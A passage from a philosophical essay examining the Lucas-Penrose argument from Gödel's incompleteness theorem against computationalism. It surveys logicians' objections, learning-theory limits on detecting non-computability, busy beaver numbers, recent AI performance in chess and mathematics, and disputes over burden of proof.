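Penrose said he would welcome a professional logician's comments, and several logicians responded. Krajewski lists criticisms by Per Lindström in 2001 and 2006 and by Shapiro in 2003, and notes that Penrose was still defending the argument at a conference in Vienna in 2006. Koellner found that the argument is invalid in DTK, his system for reasoning about truth and provability.

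Stern criticises the argument more severely, calling it "simply incoherent" because it relies on a naive notion of truth that leads to paradox. He considers several ways of adding a concept of truth to the argument and finds that the principles it then requires are still inconsistent.

Stern also shows that a different argument with the same aim can succeed. Suppose "true" follows rules that make an "or" statement true only if at least one of its halves is true. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Under these rules, neither L nor its negation is true, so "L or not L" is not true either. But every system that uses ordinary logic proves "L or not L". If everything the idealised mathematician can prove is true, no such system proves exactly what she can. Stern finds this unconvincing as an argument about minds, and he is surely right, because the result comes entirely from how one theory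 of truth treats a paradoxical sentence.

Chalmers's diagnosis also needs a qualification. In EAT, the system that Koellner used to examine Gödel's disjunction, the idealised mathematician can prove without contradiction that she never proves 0 = 1. This is because EAT treats "it is provable that" rather like "not", as a phrase attached to a sentence, whereas Chalmers's B is a predicate that applies to the codes of sentences. As Stern notes, the grammar of systems like EAT does not let us construct paradoxical sentences like G. So knowledge of one's own soundness leads to a contradiction only in a language that can express G or something similar. English is such a language, as McCullough's sentence about Penrose shows.

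But this does not help Penrose, because EAT still allows a matching program that the mathematician cannot identify. If we allow her to know that she is sound, we get Benacerraf's result again.

### A method for defeating every machine

Lucas thought that Benacerraf had misunderstood his argument. In *Satan stultified* (1968) he called it "dialectical". It gives a recipe for refuting any particular version of computationalism, rather than a direct proof that minds are not machines. The computationalist must first propose a machine, and Lucas then replies with its Gödel sentence.

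Lucas later added that the computationalist must also vouch for the machine's consistency. If there is any doubt, he asks whether the machine would prove its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and Lucas dismisses it. If it would not, it is consistent and he asserts the sentence himself. Krajewski objects that someone has to know whether the machine would prove the sentence. As with the idealised mathematician, supposing that anyone always knows this would assume the conclusion.

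Krajewski generalises this objection to cover every argument of the same type. Number all the programs that print arithmetical sentences. A method for defeating them gives, in response to program *n*, a sentence R(*n*) that is supposed to show that the program does not match us. He sets three conditions:

- The method is an algorithm.
- It responds to every consistent program. (It may respond to inconsistent ones too.)
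- If program *n* is consistent, it does not print R(*n*).

The responses do not have to be Gödel sentences, or even true. Krajewski proves that, taken together, they are inconsistent:

1. Since the method is an algorithm, some program prints all of its responses and nothing else. Call it program *k*.
2. Suppose that the responses are consistent. Then program *k* is consistent, so the method responds to it with a sentence, R(*k*), that it does not print.
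3. But program *k* prints every response, including R(*k*). This is a contradiction, so the responses are inconsistent.

Penrose might say that he needs to respond only to sound programs. But the same proof, with "sound" in place of "consistent", shows that at least one of the responses is false. A defender of the argument could avoid these results by saying that the method of responding is not an algorithm, but Krajewski replies that this assumes the non-computable ability the argument was meant to establish. Krajewski (2007) had already concluded that every variant of the argument leads to a vicious circle, inconsistency or unsoundness.

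The theorem does not show that Lucas holds contradictory beliefs. He would be committed to a contradiction only if he were willing to respond to every program, including some he wrongly took to be consistent. He could decline to respond when he was unsure, but then he might miss the one program that matched him. The theorem also does not rule out a non-algorithmic human ability to recognise consistency. Lucas and Penrose can still believe in such an ability, but they cannot derive it from Gödel's theorem.

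Krajewski illustrates this with a story about robots on the Moon. After many generations of evolution, one robot, Luke, has exactly the mathematical abilities of Lucas. Luke runs a program, but it has become too intricate for anyone to understand. He could use Lucas's argument to try to show that he is superior to Lucas, and he would be just as convinced by it as Lucas is.

### What this costs each side

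If the limit on self-knowledge applied only to computers, knowing that we are sound would be evidence that we are not computers. McCullough's example of a wider limit is a system called ZFC+, which adds every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom to ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice). No program could list these axioms, and ZFC+ correctly settles whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do. But the language of set theory can define arithmetical truth, so it can also define what follows from the axioms of ZFC+. We can therefore construct a Gödel sentence for ZFC+, and if ZFC+ is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

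The full set of arithmetical truths is an exception. Tarski's theorem shows that the language of arithmetic cannot define this set, so we cannot construct a Gödel sentence for it in that language. A reasoner that cannot describe its own beliefs can therefore escape the limit, whether or not a computer could simulate it.

This is awkward for Penrose, who believes that science can explain the brain. McCullough imagines that we eventually have a complete mathematical theory of the brain. We could then write a formula defining which statements an idealised human brain would find unassailable, and use it to construct a Gödel sentence for human beings. If we had to believe in our own soundness, we would have to accept this sentence and would contradict ourselves, even if the theory described non-computable processes. So either we cannot be certain that we are sound, or no mathematical theory can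 describe the brain. In the first case Penrose loses a premise of his second argument, and the second case leads to position D, the view that science cannot explain the mind, which he rejects.

Penrose agrees that diagonal arguments apply beyond computers, as he had already said in *Shadows*. He again answers by restricting the reasoner's judgements to P-sentences or some other limited class. That can make self-trust consistent, but it does not repair the second argument. He gave more weight than that argument to a simpler reason for rejecting computationalism, which is that if we can trust a set of rules, we can always go beyond it.

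Computationalists have to accept a limit as well. McCullough says that we cannot both understand our own reasoning well enough to formalise it and be certain that it is sound. The philosopher Haim Gaifman, in *What Godel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show* (2000), similarly concludes that if some computer simulates all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot, even in principle, fully grasp how it works. He compares this with Donald Davidson's view that psychology can never become an entirely precise science.

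A computationalist can accept this and still claim that the mind is computable. If engineers built a perfect simulation of human mathematical reasoning, nobody could prove both that it matched us and that it was sound, but there might still be strong evidence for both. McCullough finds Penrose's argument less forceful because the possibility that his own reasoning is unsound doesn't trouble him. He says that if Penrose cannot doubt his own soundness, it follows only that nothing could convince Penrose that his reasoning is computable, though it might still be.

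## What evidence could show that a mind is not computable

If mathematicians cannot tell by reflection whether their own reasoning is computable, perhaps someone else could find out by watching them. The philosopher Maudlin (1995) argues in *Between The Motion And The Act* that the data of physics ultimately concern the positions of bodies, such as needles on dials and ink on paper. So if Gödel's theorem has consequences for physics, some mathematician's hand must be able to write things that no computable theory allows.

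### Any finite record fits a table

Suppose we ask a mathematician 1,000 questions of the form "Does this program ever halt?" and write down her answers. A program can reproduce all her answers by looking up each question in a table with 1,000 entries. This works however hard the questions are, and even if all her answers are right, because only an infinite set of questions can be non-computable.

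If the questions are about whether the first 1,000 programs on a numbered list halt, a short program can answer them without the table. Some number *h* of these programs eventually halt. A short program that contains *h* can run all 1,000 in parallel until *h* of them have halted, then print "never halts" for the rest. We may not know *h*, but it is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so one of 1,001 short programs answers every question correctly.

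Maudlin uses the same idea against Penrose's claim that a computer-controlled robot would give itself away under long questioning. Penrose could not understand a sentence that took 100 millennia to pronounce, so he could respond sensibly to only a finite number of questions and follow-ups. A computer could in principle store his reply to each one, treating the whole conversation so far as a single question. It could keep this up for 100 million years, longer than Penrose could.

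Penrose called this "a very odd line of reasoning", because it would rule out every inference from observation to physical theory. Astronomers have only finitely many measurements of the planets, and a table could reproduce those too. He also objected to the size of the table. If an interrogator chooses between just two questions at each turn, there are more than 10^30 possible conversations of a hundred turns. Someone would also have to fill in the correct answers to the mathematical questions, which he thinks requires the understanding that the computer lacks.

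He is right that nobody should believe a theory just because a table fits the data. But computationalists don't believe that Penrose's brain contains such a table. They can propose a much more compact explanation, a simulation of the brain based on known physics. The table shows only that his behaviour cannot rule out every computational explanation. It is impractically large but still computable, and it exists as a mathematical object whether or not anyone could compile it.

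In *Shadows*, Penrose said that the odds against a computer getting such answers right by chance were "absurdly enormous". This is true if the computer guesses each answer separately, but for the first 1,000 programs it could guess *h* instead, with one chance in 1,001 of getting everything right. The real obstacle is the time it would then take to run the programs.

Behaviour is also poor evidence about what happens inside the brain. Maudlin imagines a super-mathematician who finishes checking every natural number, one by one, and so establishes that each is the sum of four squares. No Turing machine could finish that check, but one could reach the same answer by finding a proof. So a brain could work in a non-computable way and still give answers that a computer could give.

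Evidence that people do not reason by following rules would not be enough either. Maudlin points out that the planets don't manipulate symbols, yet computable physics describes their orbits. Similarly, even if psychologists discovered that mathematicians never carry out anything like a computation when they understand a proof, a computer might still be able to simulate the physical processes in their brains.

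### Watching for ever

Perhaps the only obstacle to showing that a mind is not computable is that people die, which limits how long anyone can observe. In *Why you'll never know whether Roger Penrose is a computer*, the philosophers Glymour and Kelly (1990) remove this limit by considering a scientist who can observe forever. Their proof belongs to formal learning theory, which deals with how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Formal Learning Theory*, 2002).

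The scientist sees a growing list of inputs and outputs. After each one she guesses "computable" or "non-computable", and she can change her mind as often as she likes. She succeeds if her guesses are all correct from some point on, even if she doesn't know when she has reached that point. Glymour and Kelly proved that no method succeeds for every possible function from inputs to outputs, even if she has non-computable abilities herself.

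They derived this from a classification of sets of functions by complexity, but a direct construction shows why it is true. If some method settles on "non-computable" exactly when the function it observes is non-computable, an opponent can choose a series of yes-or-no answers that defeats it. Let H be the endless list that correctly says, for each program in turn, whether it halts.

1. The opponent answers "no" again and again. If she did this for ever, the series would be computable, so the method cannot settle on "non-computable". At some point it must guess "computable".
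2. She then answers "yes", as a marker, and follows it with the first entry on H.
3. She returns to "no" until the method guesses "computable" again. Then she gives another "yes" and the second entry on H, and so on for ever.
4. From the finished series we could recover H by skipping to the first "yes", reading the next answer, skipping to the next "yes", and continuing in this way. If the series were computable, H would be too. But H is not computable, so neither is the series.
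5. The method has guessed "computable" infinitely many times about a non-computable series, so it never settled on "non-computable". This contradicts what we supposed.

The construction works whatever method the scientist uses, because the opponent only has to wait for the next wrong guess.

### Why "computable" is easier to establish

Suppose an ideal scientist has a complete list of the programs that always give an answer. After each observation, she finds the first program on the list that agrees with all the data so far. She guesses "computable" if it is the same program as last time and "non-computable" if it is a new one.

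If the function is computable, some program on the list matches it forever. The scientist eventually rejects every program before the first match, stops moving down the list, and guesses "computable" from then on. If the function is not computable, every program eventually disagrees with the data, so she keeps moving down the list forever and never settles on "computable".

In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) say that a method verifies a hypothesis in the limit if it settles on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true, and refutes it in the limit if it settles on "false" exactly when the hypothesis is false. By these definitions, an ideal scientist can verify in the limit that a mind is computable, but no scientist can refute it in the limit, so observation alone cannot establish Penrose's thesis that the human mind is not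 computable.

The ideal scientist needs a list that no algorithm can produce, and an ordinary computer cannot do her job by another method. Suppose that a program M settles on "computable" exactly when its data come from a computable function. Given any finite data, we can search mechanically for a continuation after which M guesses "non-computable". There must be one, because some continuations are non-computable and M cannot settle on "computable" for those. We then add the continuation to the data and repeat the search. The resulting function is computable because the search is mechanical, yet M never settles on "computable" for it, which contradicts the assumption.

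Penrose readily accepted that Turing machines cannot tell whether something is a Turing machine, since he denies that people are Turing machines. He illustrated the result about non-computable scientists with an oracle that observes an ordinary machine. The machine answers some questions correctly and runs for ever on others. The oracle knows the answers but can never be sure that the machine isn't another, very slow oracle. Penrose agreed that Glymour and Kelly were technically right but accused them of "an absurdly narrow view of what science can (and has been able to) achieve". Infinitely many theories fit the data in any science, yet scientists still make progress.

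This is a good reply to the broadest reading of their result. The proof concerns methods that must work for every possible function, with no background knowledge. If we already knew that a mind's answers matched either one particular computable function or one particular non-computable function, we could tell which by asking a single question on which the two differ. Scientists use theories to narrow the possibilities in this way. But then most of the evidence for non-computability comes from the theory, and Penrose still needs a theory that can supply it.

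### A box that seems to solve the halting problem

Suppose an engineer finds a box with two lamps, marked "halts" and "never halts". One of the lamps lights up whenever she inserts a program. Could she find out whether the box solves the halting problem?

If the "halts" lamp lights up, she can run the program and wait. If the program halts, she has confirmed the answer, but an ordinary computer could do the same. If the answer is wrong, she may wait for ever without finding out. If the "never halts" lamp lights up, she will discover a wrong answer when the program halts, but no amount of waiting will confirm a right one. For that, she needs a proof that the program never halts. If she can write out her proof from explicit axioms, a computer that searches for proofs from those axioms will eventually find it too.

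So every answer she can confirm is one that some algorithm could have given. Zytkow's challenge is to name a well-defined task that people can do and programs cannot, and anyone who tries to meet it has the same problem.

Suppose the box correctly answered ten thousand questions, including many that mathematicians settled only years later with axioms stronger than those of ZF. The engineer would have good reason to trust its next answer and to think that it did not use any algorithm she knew. But it might be searching for proofs in a powerful formal system that nobody had yet described. To conclude that it was non-computable, she would have to believe that it would be right about *every* program.

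She could test the box more thoroughly if, instead of lighting a lamp, it printed the exact number of steps after which the program halts, or 0 if the program never halts. She would then eventually detect every wrong answer. If the box prints 5,000, she runs the program and checks whether it halts at exactly that step. If it prints 0, she keeps running the program, which will eventually halt if the answer is wrong. A computer can do all these checks by running more and more programs at once, although no computer could predict all the correct answers.

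Kelly and Schulte proved a much stronger result of this kind. They describe a hypothesis that predicts exactly one outcome for every observation, and whose predictions are far harder to compute than the answers to the halting problem. A computer can still refute it with certainty, meaning it eventually rejects the hypothesis if it is false and never rejects it if it is true. They also show that this cannot happen when only finitely many outcomes are possible, as with the two lamps.

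The result removes one objection to Penrose's programme by showing that a theory can be tested even if nobody can compute what it predicts. The result does not make the theory easy to confirm. Even if the engineer never catches the improved box in a mistake, she will have checked only finitely many answers, and a lookup table could have produced all of them.

### Busy beavers

Some correct answers are too large to check in practice. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a small Turing machine can run before it halts. The busy beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

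No algorithm can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could find out whether any *n*-state machine halts by running it for BB(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. But each individual value is a number that a trivial program can print.

In 2006 the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord and several colleagues argued that minds are not computable, using a version of the busy beaver numbers that counts the marks a Turing machine leaves on its tape rather than its steps. People had already worked out the values for one to four states. Bringsjord and his colleagues thought it plausible that if people can work out the value for *n* states, they can eventually work it out for *n* + 1. By induction, people could then work out every value, which no Turing machine can do. Bringsjord and his colleagues called the argument formidable but not conclusive.

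The argument depends entirely on the step from *n* to *n* + 1. Allen Brady published a proof of the value of BB(4) in 1983, and BB(5) took until 2024, when an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved its value. The collaborators wrote programs to sort most of the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines into those that halt and those that do not, dealt with the most difficult ones separately, and had a computer check the complete proof. Because people and computers produced this result together, it does not show that people can do something computers cannot.

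Six states are much harder. In 2025 a member of the collaboration found a halting machine showing that BB(6) is greater than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Another six-state machine, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. When the collaborators described it in 2024, they had strong statistical grounds for believing that it never halts, because odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails in coin tosses, but they had no proof. If going from five states to six can require new ideas in number theory, we have little reason to assume that people can always go one state further.

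ZF also cannot prove the value of BB beyond a definite number of states. Logicians have built a machine with fewer than 750 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF and halts if it finds one. If ZF could prove the value of BB for that number of states, it could also prove that the machine never halts, because the proof would only need to simulate the machine for that many steps. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if ZF is consistent. To go further, mathematicians would need new axioms and good reason to trust them. Bringsjord's premise therefore assumes that people can always find trustworthy new axioms when they need them, which is much of what Penrose's critics dispute.

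Even if people kept finding new values, they would have found only finitely many by any given date. The numbers make the questions harder, but a finite table could still hold all the answers found by then.

### What physics could add

Penrose compares non-computability with determinism. No experiment can show directly that the world is deterministic, because we cannot rerun the universe from the same starting point. Physicists still call the classical behaviour of objects deterministic. They mean that Newton's theory, for example, is mathematically deterministic, and that experiments have confirmed it in other respects. Penrose expects the future theory that unites quantum and classical physics to be non-computable, and he expects physicists to accept its non-computability for the same sort of reason.

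A successful non-computable theory of physics would be the most promising kind of evidence for Penrose's view, because a theory can cover infinitely many cases that nobody will observe. Physicists could test it in the special cases where they can calculate its predictions. A computable rival could always be made to match the results so far, if only by adding a table of corrections. But if the non-computable theory was simple and kept predicting new results correctly, while the rival needed a new correction each time, scientists would be right to prefer the non-computable one.

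Such a theory would be strong evidence that something in nature is not computable, but it would not yet be evidence about brains. Digestion obeys the same fundamental laws as thought, and nobody thinks those laws enable the stomach to solve problems that no algorithm can solve, such as the halting problem.

Neuroscientists would therefore have to find a mechanism by which the non-computable process affects which neurons fire. If they found one, they would have shown that a computer using only the old physics would sometimes get the brain's activity wrong, but not that the process helps anyone do mathematics.

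Maudlin objects to the version of the mechanism in *Shadows*, in which quantum states collapse at random times. If mathematicians' conclusions depended on exactly when the collapses in their brains occurred, they would disagree with one another. If their conclusions did not depend on this, a computable theory of collapse would explain their agreement just as well. Penrose can avoid the dilemma only if the collapses follow a non-computable rule that leads different brains to the same truths. He replied that the proposals in *Shadows* were meant only to indicate how fast collapse might be, and that a full theory might well be non-computable.

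To connect the mechanism with understanding, experimenters would have to interfere with it and see whether people got worse at mathematics. A simple version of this experiment would be hard to interpret, because cutting off the brain's blood supply also makes people worse at mathematics, and that doesn't show that blood is non-computable. The experiments with anaesthetics and microtubules have a similar weakness.

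A better experiment would replace the process instead of stopping it. Suppose neuroscientists could substitute a device that reproduced every known effect of the process on the neurons but used a computable rule to select the outcomes. If mathematicians with the device could still remember, calculate and follow familiar proofs, but could no longer judge new P-sentences reliably, the loss of non-computable selection would be the obvious explanation. If they noticed no difference, the process would probably have no role in mathematical judgement, however unusual its physics.

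Together, this evidence would make a strong scientific case, but not a proof. The mathematicians in the experiment would have answered only finitely many questions, and some program could have given the same answers. We would infer from the theory of the mechanism that no program could match them in general, just as we trust Newton's laws to hold for eclipses no one has seen yet.

### Penrose's predictions and the performance of AI

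Besides appealing to undiscovered physics, Penrose used the weaknesses of actual computers as evidence. In 1990 he guessed that an algorithmic computer could not properly pass the Turing test, "at least not in the foreseeable future". In that test, an interrogator questions a computer and a person and has to tell which is which. Penrose did not say exactly what would count as a proper pass, but he wanted extensive back-and-forth questioning. Turing had made a more modest forecast, suggesting that by about 2000, computers might fool an average interrogator 30% of the time after five minutes.

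In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to exchange messages with a person and a computer program at the same time for five minutes, and then say which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, people chose it 73% of the time. This result easily meets Turing's standard but may not meet Penrose's, because five minutes is too short for extensive questioning.

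Penrose took some of his most vivid examples from chess. In *Shadows*, he described a position in which the computer Deep Thought had far fewer pieces than its opponent but could draw by keeping a wall of pawns closed. Instead, it captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and lost the game. Penrose concluded that the computer did not understand what the wall was for.

His institute published a similar puzzle in 2017. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but the pawns trap the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move only on dark squares. A person soon sees that White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Chess programs counted the pieces, searched huge numbers of moves and rated Black as winning.

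Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, note that many advanced chess programs misjudge positions that human experts find fairly easy. They think this is probably because the programs reason narrowly. This explanation seems right, because people can describe what they notice in such a position. They see that nothing can get through the wall, so the number of pieces behind it doesn't matter, and a programmer could write a test for that. In 2023 Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a less direct approach, training a team of chess programs to play in different styles. The team solved twice as many challenging puzzles as the single program they compared it with, including some of the positions associated with Penrose.

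Mathematics is a more important test, since Penrose's case depends on mathematical understanding. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026, AI systems were also doing research mathematics and had solved famous problems open for decades.

These systems count as algorithmic by Penrose's own definition, which includes neural networks and programs that learn, so he cannot dismiss their successes on the grounds that nobody wrote down the rules they follow. If the failures of earlier programs supported his view that computers lack something essential to understanding, the later successes must count against it. They also weaken the inference from a feeling of insight to a non-computable process, because ordinary computation can now find surprising proofs,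 which once seemed to need insight.

Penrose could reply that the systems borrow their understanding from people, since they learned from an enormous amount of human writing and mathematicians often choose the problems and guide the work. He made a similar point about the table of answers, where he thought the programmer had to supply the understanding. The reply has some force when a system repeats a familiar method, but much less when it finds a proof that nobody knew. Human mathematicians also learn from other people's writing, and we do not usually credit their discoveries to those people.

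Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem concerns what any given sound program cannot prove. He never claimed that there was a particular theorem that no computer could prove. In principle, a program that searches mechanically through all the proofs in ZF will find every theorem of ZF, including the most difficult ones. AI has shown that computers can find some of these proofs in a reasonable time. That is a remarkable fact about speed and method, but not about what is computable, and a program can prove a great many theorems without proving its own Gödel sentence.

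Panigrahy and Sharan use the diagonal argument to prove a limit of this kind for AI systems. If a system never gives a wrong answer about whether programs halt, people who assume this can prove that a certain program halts, although the system can never give that answer.

Better performance will not remove this limit, so AI's achievements do not refute the Gödel argument. The limit does not support Penrose either, because a second computer program that also assumed the system to be accurate could write out the same short proof. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from AI in general.

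## Who has to prove what

Glymour and Kelly showed that nobody can prove a mathematician is non-computable just by watching her, and no argument from Gödel's theorem has proved it either. So both sides have argued about who has the burden of proof. If it falls on your opponents and they fail to meet it, you can keep your own view without defending it. But the rules people have proposed for assigning the burden often apply to different claims.

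### Four claims

- Some algorithm reproduces human reasoning. (This is computationalism.)
- No algorithm does.
- Gödel's theorem proves that no algorithm does.
- It is possible that no algorithm does.

For mathematics, Koellner takes computationalism to mean that the idealised human mind and some idealised finite machine have the same outputs. He calls this a convenient shorthand, not an analysis of what it would mean to mechanise the mind.

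One coherent example is enough to defend the claim that human reasoning is possibly non-computable, such as a brain governed by an exact law that no computer can follow. The claim that Gödel's theorem *proves* human reasoning is non-computable is much harder to defend, because a critic needs only one way for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Chalmers offers one when he says that we might be a sound algorithm that cannot recognise its own soundness. Penrose answers that such an algorithm is implausible. This answer doesn't save the proof, though it matters a great deal to whether computationalism is true.

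Once we have settled what the idealised mathematician can do, either computationalism or its denial must be true, but refuting an argument for one does not establish the other. Feferman, for instance, accepts neither Penrose's proof nor computationalism. Artemov says his consistency result removes a supposed logical barrier to machines that verify their own reasoning. If he is right, computationalists have one fewer objection to answer, but they still have to show that such a machine could reason as people do.

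Lucas began *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) by saying that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove mechanism false. In 1990, Penrose said only that a hidden algorithm for mathematics was exceedingly unlikely. An objection that refutes Lucas may therefore only weaken Penrose's case.

### Turing's short answer

Turing (1950) discussed the argument from Gödel's theorem, which he called "the mathematical objection", in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He imagined asking a machine whether another machine, described in the question, will ever answer "yes" to any question. For some descriptions, the first machine will either answer wrongly or never answer. Turing accepted that every machine has such limits, but he said the claim that the human intellect has none "has only been stated, without any sort of proof".

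This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that we are free from these limits. A computationalist who assumes that the human intellect has the limits of a machine would also have to support that premise, since nobody has proved it.

Turing thought the objection deserved more than his short answer. He granted that catching a machine in a mistake gives us a genuine feeling of superiority, but he did not attach much importance to it, since people often give wrong answers themselves and each victory is over only one machine. Later in the paper he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view.

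Lucas replied that Turing had misjudged the contest. Lucas has to show only that no machine is the same as his mind, and he thinks one difference from each machine is enough for that. He does not have to beat all machines at once or show that minds are better than machines.

### One round of Lucas's contest

Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, his word for a computationalist, moves first. A round might go like this:

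1. The mechanist names a machine, M, which prints the theorems of PA, and says that Lucas's arithmetical judgements are the same as M's.
2. Lucas asks whether M is consistent. The mechanist says it is.
3. Lucas works out M's Gödel sentence and asserts it.
4. If M is consistent, it will never print that sentence. Lucas concludes that he is not M.
5. The mechanist can add the sentence to M and try again, but the new machine has a new Gödel sentence.

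According to Lucas, the mechanist wins if he finds a machine that Lucas cannot fault. Until he finds one, mechanism is "not proven". Lucas argues that the mechanist can never find one, and that mechanism is therefore refuted.

In *The Gödelian Argument*, a 1996 talk, Lucas (2003) says "it is for the Mechanist to make good his case" and compares the procedure to two examinations. A machine fails the first if the mechanist cannot vouch for its consistency. If the mechanist can, the machine fails the second because it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence.

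The first examination is unfair. Lucas rejects any machine whose consistency nobody can vouch for, because an inconsistent machine would affirm anything. But a machine can be consistent even if nobody can vouch for it. Lucas also does not hold himself to the same standard. In his 1968 reply to Benacerraf, he called belief in his own consistency "an act of faith" and said that no formal proof of it was possible. If Lucas can take his own consistency on faith, a mechanist should be able to do the same for a machine.

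Lucas had given another defence of his consistency in 1961. He accepted that a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency, but said that nothing of the kind follows for "a mind which is not a machine". That is true, but his argument is supposed to establish that the mind is not a machine, so he cannot assume this to justify one of its premises.

### Lewis's two objections

The philosopher David Lewis thought that other critics had missed something true and important in Lucas's argument (*Lucas against Mechanism*, 2003, first published in 1969). Lucas's rule lets one infer, from the set of sentences a machine can output, that the set is consistent. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, because true sentences cannot contradict one another. Lewis used "Lucas arithmetic" to mean everything that follows from the axioms of PA by ordinary logic and this rule.

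If PA's axioms are true, so are all the theorems of Lucas arithmetic, and no machine can generate exactly those theorems. If a machine did, the rule of Lucas arithmetic would add the statement that they were consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem the theorems would then be inconsistent. So if Lucas could recognise every theorem of Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine.

Lewis saw no reason to think that Lucas could recognise every theorem of Lucas arithmetic. Some of the proofs have infinitely many premises. Even when there are only a few, checking a use of the inference rule means checking that a given machine outputs exactly those premises, and a general method for doing that would solve the halting problem. Lucas can go beyond Peano arithmetic and still be a machine, provided that he fails to recognise at least one theorem of Lucas arithmetic.

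In *Lucas against Mechanism*, a rejoinder from 1970, Lucas (2003) said that he needed only one theorem at a time. He argued that mechanism claims all minds are machines, so one counterexample would refute it, and that he can choose his theorem after the mechanist has chosen a machine. He is right that one non-mechanical mind would be enough. But his own mind is a counterexample only if it differs from every machine, including those that no mechanist ever names.

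Lewis (1979) argues in *Lucas against Mechanism II* that the order of the exchange counts against Lucas. If Lucas asserts M's Gödel sentence only after someone accuses him of being M, then what he says depends on the accusation. What a machine says can also depend on an accusation, so we have to compare what Lucas and M each say after the accusation.

Suppose that M normally prints the theorems of PA, but when someone types "You are M", it also prints the statement that its *normal* output is consistent. This statement is true, and M would never have printed it without that input. M has now done everything that Lucas did in the round above, and it is still the same machine. Gödel's theorem allows this because the statement concerns only M's weaker, normal output.

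Lucas might instead assert that M's output *after* the accusation is consistent. If he is M, that output includes this assertion, so by Gödel's second theorem the output is inconsistent and the assertion is false. Lucas cannot rule this out by noting that his ordinary arithmetic is true. He would also need to know that the new assertion is true, which is what he is trying to show.

Lewis concluded that, for all we know, Lucas may be a machine of either type, or not a machine at all. Lewis's objection succeeds because he only has to describe a possible machine, not show that Lucas is one.

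### Does the mechanist have to name a machine?

Lucas thinks that a mechanist who will not say which machine he means has said nothing. This is too strict, because a biologist could have good evidence that brains are computable without having the program, just as detectives can know that someone inside a locked building stole a painting before they can name the thief.

Lucas also accuses Benacerraf of a fault like the one logicians call omega-inconsistency in a formal system. Benacerraf says that some machine may match Lucas, while Lucas claims to have an argument against each particular machine. This would be like checking each house in the street, finding no fire, and still saying that some house is on fire. But Lucas's argument works at best against machines that he knows to be consistent, so he has not ruled out every machine. Benacerraf's result leaves room for a machine that matches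 Lucas although Lucas cannot prove that it does.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect from 1990, Lucas (2003) quotes a demand from the statistician I. J. Good that was just as hard to meet: Lucas must *prove* he can always improve on the machine. Good added that no such proof is possible, because an engineer could use it to design a machine that always made the improvement. Lucas complained that this makes mechanism "invulnerable but unconvincing". If a mechanist will accept only abilities that somebody has specified as a program, then nothing could ever count against mechanism.

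Lucas's complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to his own rule. He insists that the mechanist specify a machine in full, but when the mechanist asks how Lucas will always find the next Gödel sentence, Lucas says that he has "got the hang of" it and will improvise.

### Why it helps to move second

Zytkow proposed a game with the opposite order of play, in which the critic of computers first has to give an example of non-algorithmic thinking and a programmer then implements it. He expected Penrose to lose. Penrose denied this in his 1990 reply, but he described the game in which someone first gives him an algorithm and he then outdoes it.

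Each side can win the challenge it chose because it gets to respond second. When two children compete to name the larger whole number, the second to speak can always win, so the result shows nothing about the children. In the same way, a programmer can write a program for any well-defined task that we can explain how to do, and every sound program of the relevant sort misses some truth. These two facts are compatible, and neither settles whether one program could do *everything* that people can do.

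Zytkow recognised this. He thought programmers could model any number of well-defined human abilities, each in a limited context, but not the unbounded variety of abilities and contexts our minds handle. So he did not treat victory in his game as proof of computationalism, which he rejected. His challenge is a good test of Penrose's examples, but it would be no fairer than Lucas's as a rule for deciding the whole dispute.

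### Working hypotheses and new physics

McDermott, an AI researcher, puts the burden of proof on his own side. He says that anyone who wants to believe that AI will never explain the mind "might as well", because its proponents must show that it will. He defends the idea that the brain is a computer only as a working hypothesis. He also warns that AI cannot win if one side says "You can't prove AI is possible" and the other replies "you can't prove it's not".

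McDermott does apply his rule to his opponents. He points out that Penrose doesn't explain how quantum effects in the brain would produce insight, and says that Penrose's theory is appealing only because the computational alternative is supposedly weak. The rule is a little too generous in one respect. Someone who merely doubts that AI will explain the mind has nothing to prove, but "AI will never explain the mind" is a prediction about all future research, and it needs as much evidence as the opposite prediction. His rule also concerns whether AI will explain the mind, which is a separate question from whether computationalism is true. Engineers might simulate a brain perfectly and still not understand how it does mathematics, in which case computationalism would be true but AI would not have explained the mind.

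Thomas Breuel, a computer scientist at MIT who also commented on Penrose in 1990, thought it premature to postulate anything more powerful than a Turing machine. Nobody knew of a physical process that could be used to build such a device, and no concrete theory in psychology had needed one. He did not rule out that the brain could exceed a Turing machine, and said that AI could adopt stronger models if researchers ever needed them.

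Penrose agrees about known physics, which is why he wants a new theory. But Breuel's point about psychology is weaker than it sounds, because he admitted that nobody yet understood mathematical reasoning well enough to begin formulating testable theories of it. If there were no detailed theories of such reasoning, none could have required non-computable processes. A supporter of Penrose could equally have said that it was premature to assume Turing machines would be enough.

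Breuel's rule is good advice about what to work on, because it is reasonable to try familiar tools before inventing new ones. But a premature hypothesis may still be true.

### Treating an opponent's failure as support

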